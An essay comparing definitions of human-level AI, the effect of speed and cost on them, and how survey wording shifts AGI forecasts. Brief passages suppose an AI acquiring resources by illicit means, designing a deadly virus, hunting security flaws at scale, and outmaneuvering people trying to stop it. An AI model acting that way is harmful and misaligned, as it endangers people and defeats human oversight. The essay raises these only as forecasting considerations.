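Much of a language model's work is sequential, because each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, a chip has to read the part of the model that it stores. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates that an Nvidia H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, which corresponds to 42 tokens a second. Adding chips and giving each one different layers of the model doesn't produce any token sooner, because every token still has to pass through the chips in turn. Splitting each layer across several chips does save time, until the chips spend too long exchanging results.

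Better methods can reduce the sequential part. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI reports that this can double the speed without raising cost or lowering quality.

Some of the steps that must be done in order happen outside the computer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of an AI chef who bakes a hundred soufflés, improving the technique after each one. A hundred ovens could bake them all at once, but then every soufflé would use the same unimproved technique. A human chef has to wait for the oven too, so the wait limits how far ahead of the chef the AI can get but doesn't raise the AI's slowdown factor.

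Waits that only the AI faces are worse. If a person does a task in 10 minutes, but company rules make an AI wait 15 minutes for someone to approve its plan, the AI will never do the task in real time, however fast it runs. The delay formula gives a finite answer only because it assumes that every part of the task gets faster.

### Human-level at any cost, or at human cost

Slowness also makes an AI's work more expensive. The cost of getting an hour's worth of human work from an AI is its running cost per hour multiplied by its slowdown factor. An AI that costs $10 an hour to run and has a slowdown factor of 1,000 would cost $10,000 to do what a worker earning $25 an hour does in one hour.

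If speed triples every year and the running cost stays at $10 an hour, this AI matches the worker's cost after 5.5 years, when its slowdown factor has fallen to 2.5. It reaches real time about ten months later. At $100 an hour, it reaches real time first, after 6.3 years, and matches the worker's cost after 7.5.

AI Impacts distinguishes human-level AI at any cost and speed from AI that is as cheap as a person and usable in the same situations, and argues that the two matter for different questions. The first is relevant to how people will respond to human-level AI and whether such an AI would use illicit means to acquire resources and cause destruction. The second is relevant to AI replacing workers, very rapid economic growth, and legitimate AI development speeding up into an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster.

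The gap between the two dates is hard to estimate. AI Impacts note that few computer applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests that an early human-level AI would soon become affordable. But some applications cost far more, and an early AI might be slow as well as expensive. They conclude that one can't usefully infer the delay from falling hardware prices alone.

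### A forecast with a limit of $25 an hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders built a cost limit into their forecast, which they entered in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The organizers were interested in AI that could quickly learn nearly all valuable tasks and do them at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set human cost at $25 an hour, which had to cover running the AI, a share of its training, and a robot body where the work needs one. They deliberately chose a high figure, above what 90 percent of the world's workers earned, so that their conclusion would not depend on a technicality.

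They estimated a 16 percent chance that the cost of running such an AI would fall below the limit by 2043, assuming that people had invented the necessary algorithms and a way for AI to learn faster than humans. This was the lowest of the ten probabilities in their forecast. The others covered robots, chip production, regulation, wars and similar obstacles. Multiplying all ten gave an overall probability of 0.4 percent.

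The 16 percent comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second. An H100 chip performed about 10^15 in practice and might cost $2.50 an hour at scale. Matching a brain would take 100,000 to a million chips, costing $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, and reaching $25 an hour would require about a 100,000-fold improvement. They expected better hardware to provide at most a hundredfold, so the rest would have to come from AI that needs far less computation than a brain. They thought this was possible, and allowed for AI needing up to 10,000 times less or more computation than a brain.

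In the three years since, hardware has improved faster than they assumed. They assumed that AI chips' performance per dollar would rise by about 27 percent a year, or 38-fold over 15 years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, it has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, it would rise nearly 400-fold in 15 years, but the full 100,000-fold improvement would still take 29 years from hardware alone.

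The larger surprise is how little computation useful work requires. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart in December 2025 to estimate what agents charge for software work that would take a person an hour:

| Agent | Shorter tasks | Tasks near the limit of its ability |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

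A human software engineer cost about $120. Ord warns that the figures for OpenAI's models, GPT-5 and o3, may be several times too high. But the agents succeed half the time at these costs. If a user has to pay for two attempts to get one success, GPT-5's cost rises from $13 to $26, just over the limit.

A rough calculation for 2026 gives a similar result. At the speeds in *TraceLab*, an agent that generated text without pause would produce 198,000 to 266,000 tokens an hour, which would cost $10 to $13 at Astra's price. Sending the model a 100,000-token record 50 times in that hour would add $50 at the full input price, although OpenAI has separate rates for text it has stored from earlier requests. These costs are per hour of running time, so an agent that works twice as fast as a person costs half as much for each hour's worth of human work.

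AI therefore already does some skilled work for less than $25 an hour, and costs thousands of times less than the estimate based on the brain. This is a good reason to think 16 percent was too low. It doesn't show that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were wrong about 2043, because their $25 limit applies to nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones. Even if the cost condition were certain to be met, their other nine estimates would still give only 2.5 percent.

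### Moravec's hardware forecasts

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The price of that computing power would have to fall 10,000-fold in about 20 years, or by a factor of 1.58 a year, close to the rate Epoch AI has measured for AI chips since 2023.

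Under Moravec's approach, a computer that performed 10 billion operations a second would run the humanlike program 1,000 times too slowly. At the rate of improvement he uses, a computer of the same price would run it in real time 15 years later.

In 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this kind of forecast. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when computers can run on 20 watts. Computers use both energy and computation differently from brains, so matching a brain on either is weak evidence of when someone will know how to build the AI. Some readers replied that he had been unfair to Moravec, who had forecast when the hardware would be cheap enough and had allowed time for the software to follow.

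The hardware did arrive early. By 2017 a graphics card for home computers that cost about $700 could do more than 10 trillion calculations a second, but nobody had a humanlike program to run on it. Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain also differ. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure is 10 million to 100 million times Moravec's, and chips improving at 49 percent a year would take 40 to 46 years to close that gap. Forecasts based on these estimates can therefore differ by four decades, so they aren't much help in choosing a date.

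Any value of *k* is a guess until a slow human-level system exists. Testers can then time the system and find *k* without knowing anything about the brain, so Yudkowsky's criticism doesn't affect the delay formula from that point on.

### When slow AI is useful anyway

One argument for leaving speed out of the definition is that many slow copies can do a lot of work. If checking a document takes a person 10 minutes, an AI with a slowdown factor of 1,000 takes a week. But 10,000 copies could check 10,000 documents in that week, as much as 10 people working around the clock. That is fast enough for an archive that has gone unread for decades. However, buyers of AI hardware generally care about speed as well as the number of copies. A test described in Artificial Analysis' *All articles* measures how many agents a system can run per megawatt of power, and requires the system to meet targets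 for how soon each agent starts to respond and how fast it writes.

Another argument is that some results are worth waiting for. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found with Astra's help, about unusually large gaps between prime numbers. It improved part of a bound that had not changed for more than 80 years. A second proof concerned small gaps. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced that distance to 240, and Astra helped reduce it to 186.

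If the first proof had taken Astra a year, it would have been almost as valuable, since nobody had a deadline and mathematicians can check a proof however long it took to find. It isn't clear that a year would have been slow, because no person had found the improvement in eight decades, so there is no human time to compare it with. But some waits would be too long. If a mathematician could prove a theorem in a year, an AI with a slowdown factor of 10 would need a decade, and one with a factor of 1,000 would need a millennium.

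A slow first system might also not stay slow for long, because investors would see that human-level AI is possible. If speed had been doubling every two years and new investment made it triple every year, the delay for a slowdown factor of 1,000 would fall from 20 years to 6.3. However, it is easier to buy more machines than faster ones, and a demonstration could also lead governments to intervene. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 30 percent chance that regulation would prevent their kind of AI by 2043, partly because they expected working AGI to alarm people.

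The most serious argument is that a slow system could already be dangerous. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that cost is irrelevant to a catastrophe that an AI needs to cause only once, such as by designing a deadly virus. Speed still matters, however. If a person would need a month of continuous work to design the virus, an AI with a slowdown factor of 1,000 would need about 83 years, which gives people time to notice and stop it. Harm that divides into separate tasks could come much sooner. If a person needs 2 hours to search a program for a security flaw, 10,000 copies of the slow AI could search 10,000 programs in about 83 days.

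How well these arguments work depends on the task and on how slow the AI is:

| Task | Person | Slowdown factor of 10 | Slowdown factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 5 seconds | 50 seconds: frustrating | 83 minutes: useless |
| Planning tomorrow's deliveries | 1 hour | 10 hours: usable if started early | 42 days: useless |
| Checking a document in an archive | 10 minutes | 100 minutes: useful | 7 days: useful with many copies |
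| Proving a theorem | 1 year | 10 years: possibly worth the wait | 1,000 years: useless |

AI that runs 10 times slower than real time could still be useful for most work without a tight deadline. If it runs 1,000 times slower, it could be useful only for short, independent tasks that can wait, such as the archive. Someone who wants to know when AI could do that sort of work can drop the real-time condition and ask how many copies people could afford to run.

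## Comparing the definition with others in use

Most other definitions of human-level AI have no real-time condition. They also differ in which work counts, whom the AI is compared with and how much the AI may cost. A system can therefore meet one company's definition of AGI and still fall far short of the milestone in an expert survey.

### Definitions based on the mind

An early definition of AGI, from Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), does include speed. It covers AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". The systems must also reason with general knowledge and be usable in nearly any part of industry or war that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. They don't have to be conscious. Gubrud was writing about arms races and expected new technology to leave governments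 less time to respond to a warning, so a slow system would have been of little use for the purposes he had in mind.

A computer could match the speed of a brain without working in real time. Gubrud points out that electronic components already passed signals a million times faster than neurons. A computer that fast could still take a week to make a decision that takes a person a minute, if its program needed enough steps. His definition excludes such a computer only because it would be too slow to use for flying an airplane.

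The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates speed from intelligence, so by his definition a machine that runs faster but is otherwise unchanged is no more intelligent. He defines AI as a system "at least as intelligent as an average human", and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He assumes for the sake of argument that one measure of intelligence can rank every system, an assumption Pat Hayes rejected in his interview with Kruel.

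Chalmers uses these terms to argue that AI would lead to AI+ and then to superintelligence, as machines designed better machines. Speed matters to this argument even though his definitions leave it out, because he expects each step to follow within decades of the one before. If people would need 10 years to design AI+, an AI with average human ability and a slowdown factor of 1,000 would need 10,000 years, so people would design it first.

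### Definitions based on work

Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes him suggesting that progress be measured by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His examples include receptionists, roofers' helpers, paralegals, and marriage and family counselors. The test therefore covers both physical and emotional work, while the four-part definition excludes emotional work.

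Nilsson required only that machines be able to take over the jobs, not that they had already done so. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), this was partly because many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggested giving a machine the vocational exam for each job on a fixed list, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's license. It admitted that this was a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass all the exams.

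Müller and Bostrom (2016) needed a short definition for the 2012–2013 survey they report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence" because it provoked resistance, and defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert wrote back to ask what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have explained "most" too, since it could mean most professions on a list or the professions that most people work in. If 10 professions out of 100 employ 70 percent of all workers, an AI that can do only those 10 meets the definition when testers count workers but not when they count professions.

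AI Impacts' surveys set a much higher standard. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) kept this wording for the 2023 survey. The survey asked respondents to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Its definition of full automation of labor is almost the same but refers to occupations instead of tasks.

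Another survey, conducted in 2019 and reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used the abbreviation HLMI for something easier to achieve. It asked when machines would collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task in 2019". The four-part definition requires a single system, but ten thousand programs that each did only one task could together meet the survey's definition.

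OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, which quotes that definition in its guide *AGI*, reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last for months.

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI instead of one threshold. The lowest, Emerging AGI, matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso AGI start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and Superhuman AGI outperforms every skilled person.

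For the interviews with 17 AI safety experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organization FAR AI, McLean (2024) defined human-level AI in terms of cost, as a system that can do "roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human". Participants often called the definition dumb and answered a question they preferred. One of them, Daniel Filan, imagined Google with unlimited human-level language models, which would be like hiring an endless supply of graduates. He thought the company would soon run out of people to supervise them. This is a problem for any definition that counts tasks one at a time, since a system that can do each task in an office may still be unable to run it.

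Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, wrote the most adjustable version. He turned Müller and Bostrom's wording into four numbers, which others can change to suit their own questions. In his version, a machine qualifies if it can do 95 percent of the occupations on a US government list as well as the median worker in each, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost.

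### What each definition specifies

| Definition | Abilities | Comparison group | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-part definition | Non-emotional reasoning and problem solving | Average person | Real time | Unstated |
| Gubrud's AGI | General reasoning for industry and war | Human brain | At least close to the brain's | Unstated |
| Nilsson's employment test | Jobs people do for pay | Whatever is acceptable in the job | Unstated | Unstated |
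| Chalmers's AI | Overall intelligence | Average human | Separate from intelligence | Unstated |
| Chalmers's AI+ | Overall intelligence | Most intelligent human | Separate from intelligence | Unstated |
| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Most professions | Typical human | Unstated | Unstated |
| AI Impacts' HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Unstated | Less than a worker |
| AI Impacts' full automation of labor | Every occupation | Human workers | Unstated | Less than a worker |
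| HLMI in *Forecasting AI Progress* | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median person paid to do the task | Unstated | Unstated |
| Muehlhauser's HLMI | 95% of occupations | Median worker in the occupation | Unstated | Up to 10,000 times a worker |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans | Unstated | Unstated |
| Google DeepMind's levels | A wide range of non-physical tasks | From unskilled people to the best skilled adults | Unstated | Unstated |
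| McLean's human-level AI | Roughly all valuable cognitive tasks | A human | Unstated | Less than a human |
| METR's AGI | Vast majority of non-physical work | Experts | Unstated | Unstated |

Only the four-part definition and Gubrud's set a minimum speed. Hendrycks and colleagues' framework also tests speed, but as one ability among ten.

Some of the other definitions imply a speed without giving one. Nilsson's test requires a system to do a job acceptably, which excludes very slow systems from most work with the public. A receptionist who takes 83 minutes to greet a caller, for example, would fail. In OpenAI's charter, "outperform" could refer to the quality of the work, the amount done in a day, or both.

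A limit on cost is a poor substitute for a limit on time. If an AI with a slowdown factor of 1,000 cost one cent an hour to run, it would do an hour of human work for $10. That is cheaper than a worker who earns $25 an hour, but the employer would wait about 42 days for the result.

### Ngo's t-AGI

Richard Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, thinks that a yes-or-no threshold becomes less useful as AI gets closer to it. He proposes a scale based on how long people have to do a task. A system is a *t*-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* for the task. He gives examples for six values of *t*:

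| *t* | What the system must do better than most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia questions, recognize objects in pictures |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short passage, blur an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Diagnose patients, write short articles, sit exams |
| 1 day | Negotiate business deals, develop new apps, review scientific papers |
| 1 month | Found a startup, write a new operating system |
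| 1 year | Almost everything |

Ngo compares AI with experts because most people have little experience with most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess or programming means little. By his standard, even a 1-minute AGI is better than the average person at many things. His time limits stop at a year because he thinks people can nearly always split longer projects into parts. A commenter objected that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes longer than a year and can't obviously be split up.

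Another commenter objected that experts bring years of learning to a task that takes a second. The physicist Ed Witten, for example, could answer questions about string theory instantly, using intuitions built up over a long time. Ngo replied that a month of original research is a one-month task, so it would be unfair to ask an AI about the results as if they were a one-second task. This reply works only if the tester decides what the experts may already know when they begin the task. The commenter suggested limiting them to knowledge that appears many times on the internet.

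The time limit in Ngo's scale applies only to people. He deliberately leaves aside how long the AI runs and how many copies of it there are, and explained in the discussion that he was comparing what AI can do "in any amount of time" with what people can do in a limited time. A system could take 1,000 years over a project that takes an expert one year and still be a 1-year AGI. Much like METR's time horizon, the scale measures the length of human work that an AI can match, not how long a user would wait for the result.

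It becomes a measure of real time if the AI has the same limit as the experts. The system must then beat most experts who have time *t*, and must itself finish within *t*. Suppose an AI takes 30 seconds to start and then works 10 times as fast as a person, so that a task that takes an expert *t* seconds takes the AI 30 + *t*/10 seconds:

| Expert's time | AI's time | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|
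| 5 seconds | 30.5 seconds | 6.1 |
| 1 minute | 36 seconds | 0.6 |
| 1 hour | 6.5 minutes | 0.11 |

The two times are equal when *t* is about 33 seconds. If the AI does better work than most experts on tasks of up to a day, it is a real-time *t*-AGI for *t* from about 33 seconds to one day. It would be frustratingly slow in conversation but would write excellent reports. Under a yes-or-no test of real time, it would have to either fail because of the conversations or pass because of the reports.

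One reader of Ngo's post suggested recording the AI's running time and power use next to the human time. Someone replied that the difference between a lot of computation in a short time and less computation over a long time would matter eventually, but wasn't crucial to track yet. However, the difference is already crucial for anyone who has to wait for the answer.

### Three imagined systems

The differences between the definitions are easier to see with examples. Suppose that three systems can each work without supervision and can control a good robot when a job needs one:

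- The slow expert does every kind of work as well as a professional in the top tenth of the field, but has a slowdown factor of 1,000. It costs $10 an hour to run, so an hour's worth of human work costs $10,000.
- The average all-rounder is as good as the average adult at everything, including learning a new job. It works at human speed and costs $10 an hour.
- The fast system with gaps is also as good as a top-tenth professional, works 10 times as fast as a person and charges $1 for an hour's worth of human work. But it fails at 2 percent of tasks, all of them ordinary, such as counting the boxes in a photograph or following a route on a map.

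| Definition | Slow expert | Average all-rounder | Fast system with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-part definition | No: too slow | Yes | Depends on the scoring rule |
| Gubrud's AGI | No: too slow | Probably, after training | Probably |
| Nilsson's employment test | Few jobs | Mainly entry-level jobs | Most jobs |
| Chalmers's AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, on an overall measure |
| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Only if speed doesn't matter | Depends on "typical human" | Yes |
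| AI Impacts' HLMI | No: too expensive | No: no better than workers | No: fails some tasks |
| HLMI in *Forecasting AI Progress* | Yes, if only quality counts | No: worse than paid workers | Yes |
| Muehlhauser's HLMI | Yes, if it already knows the jobs | No: too little skill | No: too few occupations |
| OpenAI's charter | Only if speed doesn't matter | No: doesn't outperform people | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Expert | Emerging | Expert |
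| McLean's human-level AI | No: too expensive | No: too little skill | Probably |
| Ngo's *t*-AGI | Yes, at every *t* | No: doesn't beat experts | Yes, at every *t* |

The slow expert easily meets Muehlhauser's cost limit. Its work costs 400 times as much as a $25-an-hour worker's, and he allows 10,000 times. The six-month limit on training is a bigger obstacle if the system doesn't already know the job, because six months at a thousandth of human speed equals just over four hours of human study.

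The average all-rounder reasons as well and as fast as an ordinary person, but it fails most of the definitions that refer to work because they compare it with people who have trained for that work. It meets Müller and Bostrom's definition if "typical human" means anyone at all, since a typical person would also be a poor surgeon, but not if the phrase means a typical surgeon. Someone who thinks of human-level AI as a machine with the abilities of an ordinary adult will therefore misread a forecast that uses almost any of these definitions.

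The result for the fast system with gaps depends on whether the definition counts tasks or occupations. It can do 98 percent of tasks, above the 90 percent in *Forecasting AI Progress*. But suppose every occupation consists of 20 tasks, the failures fall on them at random, and a single failure disqualifies the system from the occupation. The system can then do 0.98^20, or 67 percent, of occupations, which is enough for "most professions" but well below Muehlhauser's 95 percent. The share of real occupations would be higher if an employer could give the map reading to someone else, but the definitions rarely make clear whether that is allowed.

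This system is probably closer than the other two to what engineers will build. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the experts McLean interviewed, gave a probability of around 40 percent that the first AI to automate most human labor would seem much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others. Under AI Impacts' wording, such a system could transform the economy for years without counting as HLMI.

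### The argument against AGI as a goal

Some researchers think the field should stop organizing its work around terms like this. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that the goal of AGI makes six existing problems in AI research worse.

People who use the term "AGI" can appear to agree when they mean different things by it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do, but news reports in December 2024 described an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined it as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Vague goals also lead to bad science, because nobody can refute a claim that has no exact meaning. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of researchers who treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".

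A third complaint is that definitions of intelligence present value judgments as technical facts. The four-part definition is open to this objection because it leaves out emotional skills, and so counts a bookkeeper's work as part of human-level ability but excludes much of a counselor's. There are practical reasons for leaving these skills out, but a society that valued care more highly might include them.

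The paper also criticizes how the field chooses its goals. Researchers can end up pursuing goals because of luck or money, as when they seek top scores on benchmarks that show users little about how a system will perform in real work. Developers who promise a general system can put off deciding what it is for. Because the largest projects need enormous computing power, a few companies set the field's direction, while experts in other disciplines and the people affected have little influence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing the single general goal with many specific ones and involving more kinds of people in choosing them.

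They also consider the reply that the goal should be kept and defined better. They acknowledge that Morris and colleagues' levels may help, particularly if a standard names the risks it is meant to address. But they think people want AGI as a goal mostly because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word is now too hyped for a careful definition to fix.

Forecasters and regulators need a precise threshold for human-level AI, even if researchers don't. MIRI observes that people did useful work on numbers and on self-driving cars before they had precise definitions of either. But if one expert expects human-level AI in 10 years and another in 40, nobody can tell whether they disagree until both have said what event they mean. Muehlhauser complained that forecasts of HLMI rarely specified the event, which left him unsure how to combine them. Similarly, if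 a law requires extra testing for "advanced AI" without defining the term, each developer can decide that its own system is not advanced.

These positions are mostly compatible. Muehlhauser's four numbers are as specific as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could ask for, and someone can use them to date an event without wanting it to happen. They disagree mainly about whether a threshold can remain a measurement once money depends on it. The history of benchmarks suggests that developers will aim at whatever number others use to judge them. Using several thresholds reduces this problem, since a system tuned to pass one may still fail the rest. A threshold also doesn't have to include the term AGI, since a law could name the tasks instead.

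### Which definition suits which purpose

A forecast about jobs needs a limit on cost, because employers won't replace a worker with something more expensive. For such a forecast, Muehlhauser suggests asking when machines could replace the median worker in 70 percent of occupations, at the cost of a human worker and after 12 months of training. AI Impacts' full automation of labor describes a more distant point, when people have no economic advantage left except being human.

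An average over all occupations is the wrong measure for the risk that people lose control of AI. Muehlhauser would choose a few relevant occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and require AI to match the top tenth of workers after one month of training, at any cost. He doesn't mention speed, so his version would include an AI that performs like an expert but slowly. A forecaster concerned about an AI that outmaneuvers people while they try to stop it should add a time limit. A forecaster concerned about an AI producing a single dangerous design could leave the limit out, because such a design might be worth a long wait.

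Scales are better than thresholds for tracking progress from year to year. Nilsson's fraction of jobs, Google DeepMind's levels and Ngo's *t* can all show that AI has improved even when it still fails a yes-or-no test. Ngo's scale is the most informative about long projects, provided the tester also records how long the AI takes. Chalmers's AI and AI+ suit philosophical arguments about what would follow if machines became more intelligent than people, but they are too abstract to test.

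A contract or a law needs wording that an outsider can check. The definition in OpenAI's charter is a poor model because the parties could argue indefinitely about "most" and "outperform". A profit threshold of $100 billion is easy to verify, but profit depends on prices and competition as well as ability, and a company might reach the threshold with a system that cannot plan a journey. A list of tasks with a required score, a comparison group and a time limit takes longer to write but leaves less room for dispute.

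The four-part definition is most useful when someone has to deal with the AI directly and cannot wait, as in a conversation or when working on a problem together. It is also one of the few definitions that an ordinary person could meet.

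## Reading forecasts that use different definitions

A small change in a question's wording can shift forecasts of human-level AI by decades, even among people with similar expertise. Comparing two published dates therefore requires comparing the questions too.

### Tasks and occupations in the 2023 survey

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. They asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor would be feasible. HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation requires the same for every occupation.

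| | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| Machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Told to assume no major disruption to science | Yes | No |
| Questions about particular jobs first | No | Yes |
| 10 percent chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50 percent chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50 percent date in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50 percent date in the 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

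The 50 percent dates are 69 years apart, yet the milestones are almost the same. An occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues make this argument and say they don't know what explains the gap.

They suggest that respondents may not have linked tasks to occupations so closely. "Task" might bring to mind a short, well-defined piece of work, while "occupation" suggests years of experience and responsibility for the result.

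The gap may also exist partly because respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the HLMI question, but this probably explains only a small part of it. If someone saw a 10 percent chance of a disruption that stopped AI progress, their 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 would fall to 45 percent, which would delay the 50 percent date by years but not by seven decades.

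The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such an occupation is likely to give a late date for all jobs. A survey could test this by asking about both milestones with the same instruction and no other questions first.

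The format of the question also changed the answers. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a milestone being reached, and the other half gave the chance by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For HLMI, the 50 percent date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. That difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

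### An expert panel's date and its conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a more detailed milestone. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by how people performed in 2025. It must do this on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor, but the definition sets no time limit.

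The median expert gave 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) gave 2047. But these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80 percent likely. To get the overall chance by a given year, a reader has to multiply by 0.8:

| Year | Experts' chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
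| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly the median of each person's product.

The panelists were also forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expected AGI in 2040 but thought the others would take five years to accept it should have answered 2045.

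Recent progress suggests that the dates are too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The panel also forecast METR's time horizon for 80 percent success, a stricter version of the 50 percent horizon. The median expert expected the longest such horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed.

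### Forecasts that include speed

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, set an explicit speed for a narrower milestone, the superhuman coder, which must do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. This is a slowdown factor of about 0.03. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5 percent of its computing power. The definition therefore sets requirements for latency, throughput and computing power.

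One method in the forecast treats speed and cost as a separate step, which begins when AI can do the work at human speed and cost. In months of progress at the 2024 rate, Lifland's median estimate for this step was 6.9, Jurkovic's was 6, and forecasters at the company FutureSearch estimated 13.5. Schwarz explains in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that FutureSearch expected the price of a token to fall about 10-fold a year, while the others had started from a 50-fold fall. All these forecasters may have allowed too little time, because they relied on falling prices instead of rising speed.

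For the whole milestone, Jurkovic's median was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033. All three used the same definition, so different wording can't explain the five-year gap. They disagreed most about how long AI would need to learn to work without outside feedback, such as automatic tests of its code. FutureSearch allowed 14 months more for this than the others.

A newer forecast replaces the number with a choice that a company might face. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an automated coder as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Speed and cost would both affect that choice, but the definition sets no limit on either. Their dates from August 2026 assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

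| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts are similar for the near future, with 10 percent dates within five months of one another. They differ much more on the latest plausible date, with 90 percent dates up to 40 years apart. A reader who saw only the 50 percent dates would miss both facts.

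Lifland and colleagues also give a simple model in which the exact threshold hardly matters. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If *u* is the uplift today, *U* is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, then:

months until the milestone = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the median figure in their full model, adds less than four months. When progress is exponential and fast, a somewhat stricter definition delays the date only slightly. Respondents who put HLMI and full automation 69 years apart must have expected much slower progress near the end, or understood the milestones very differently.

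Forecasts also change when the definition stays the same. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's 50 percent date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August it was November 2027. He made the earlier change partly because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had thought an automated coder would need an 80 percent time horizon of three years, and he lowered that to one year.

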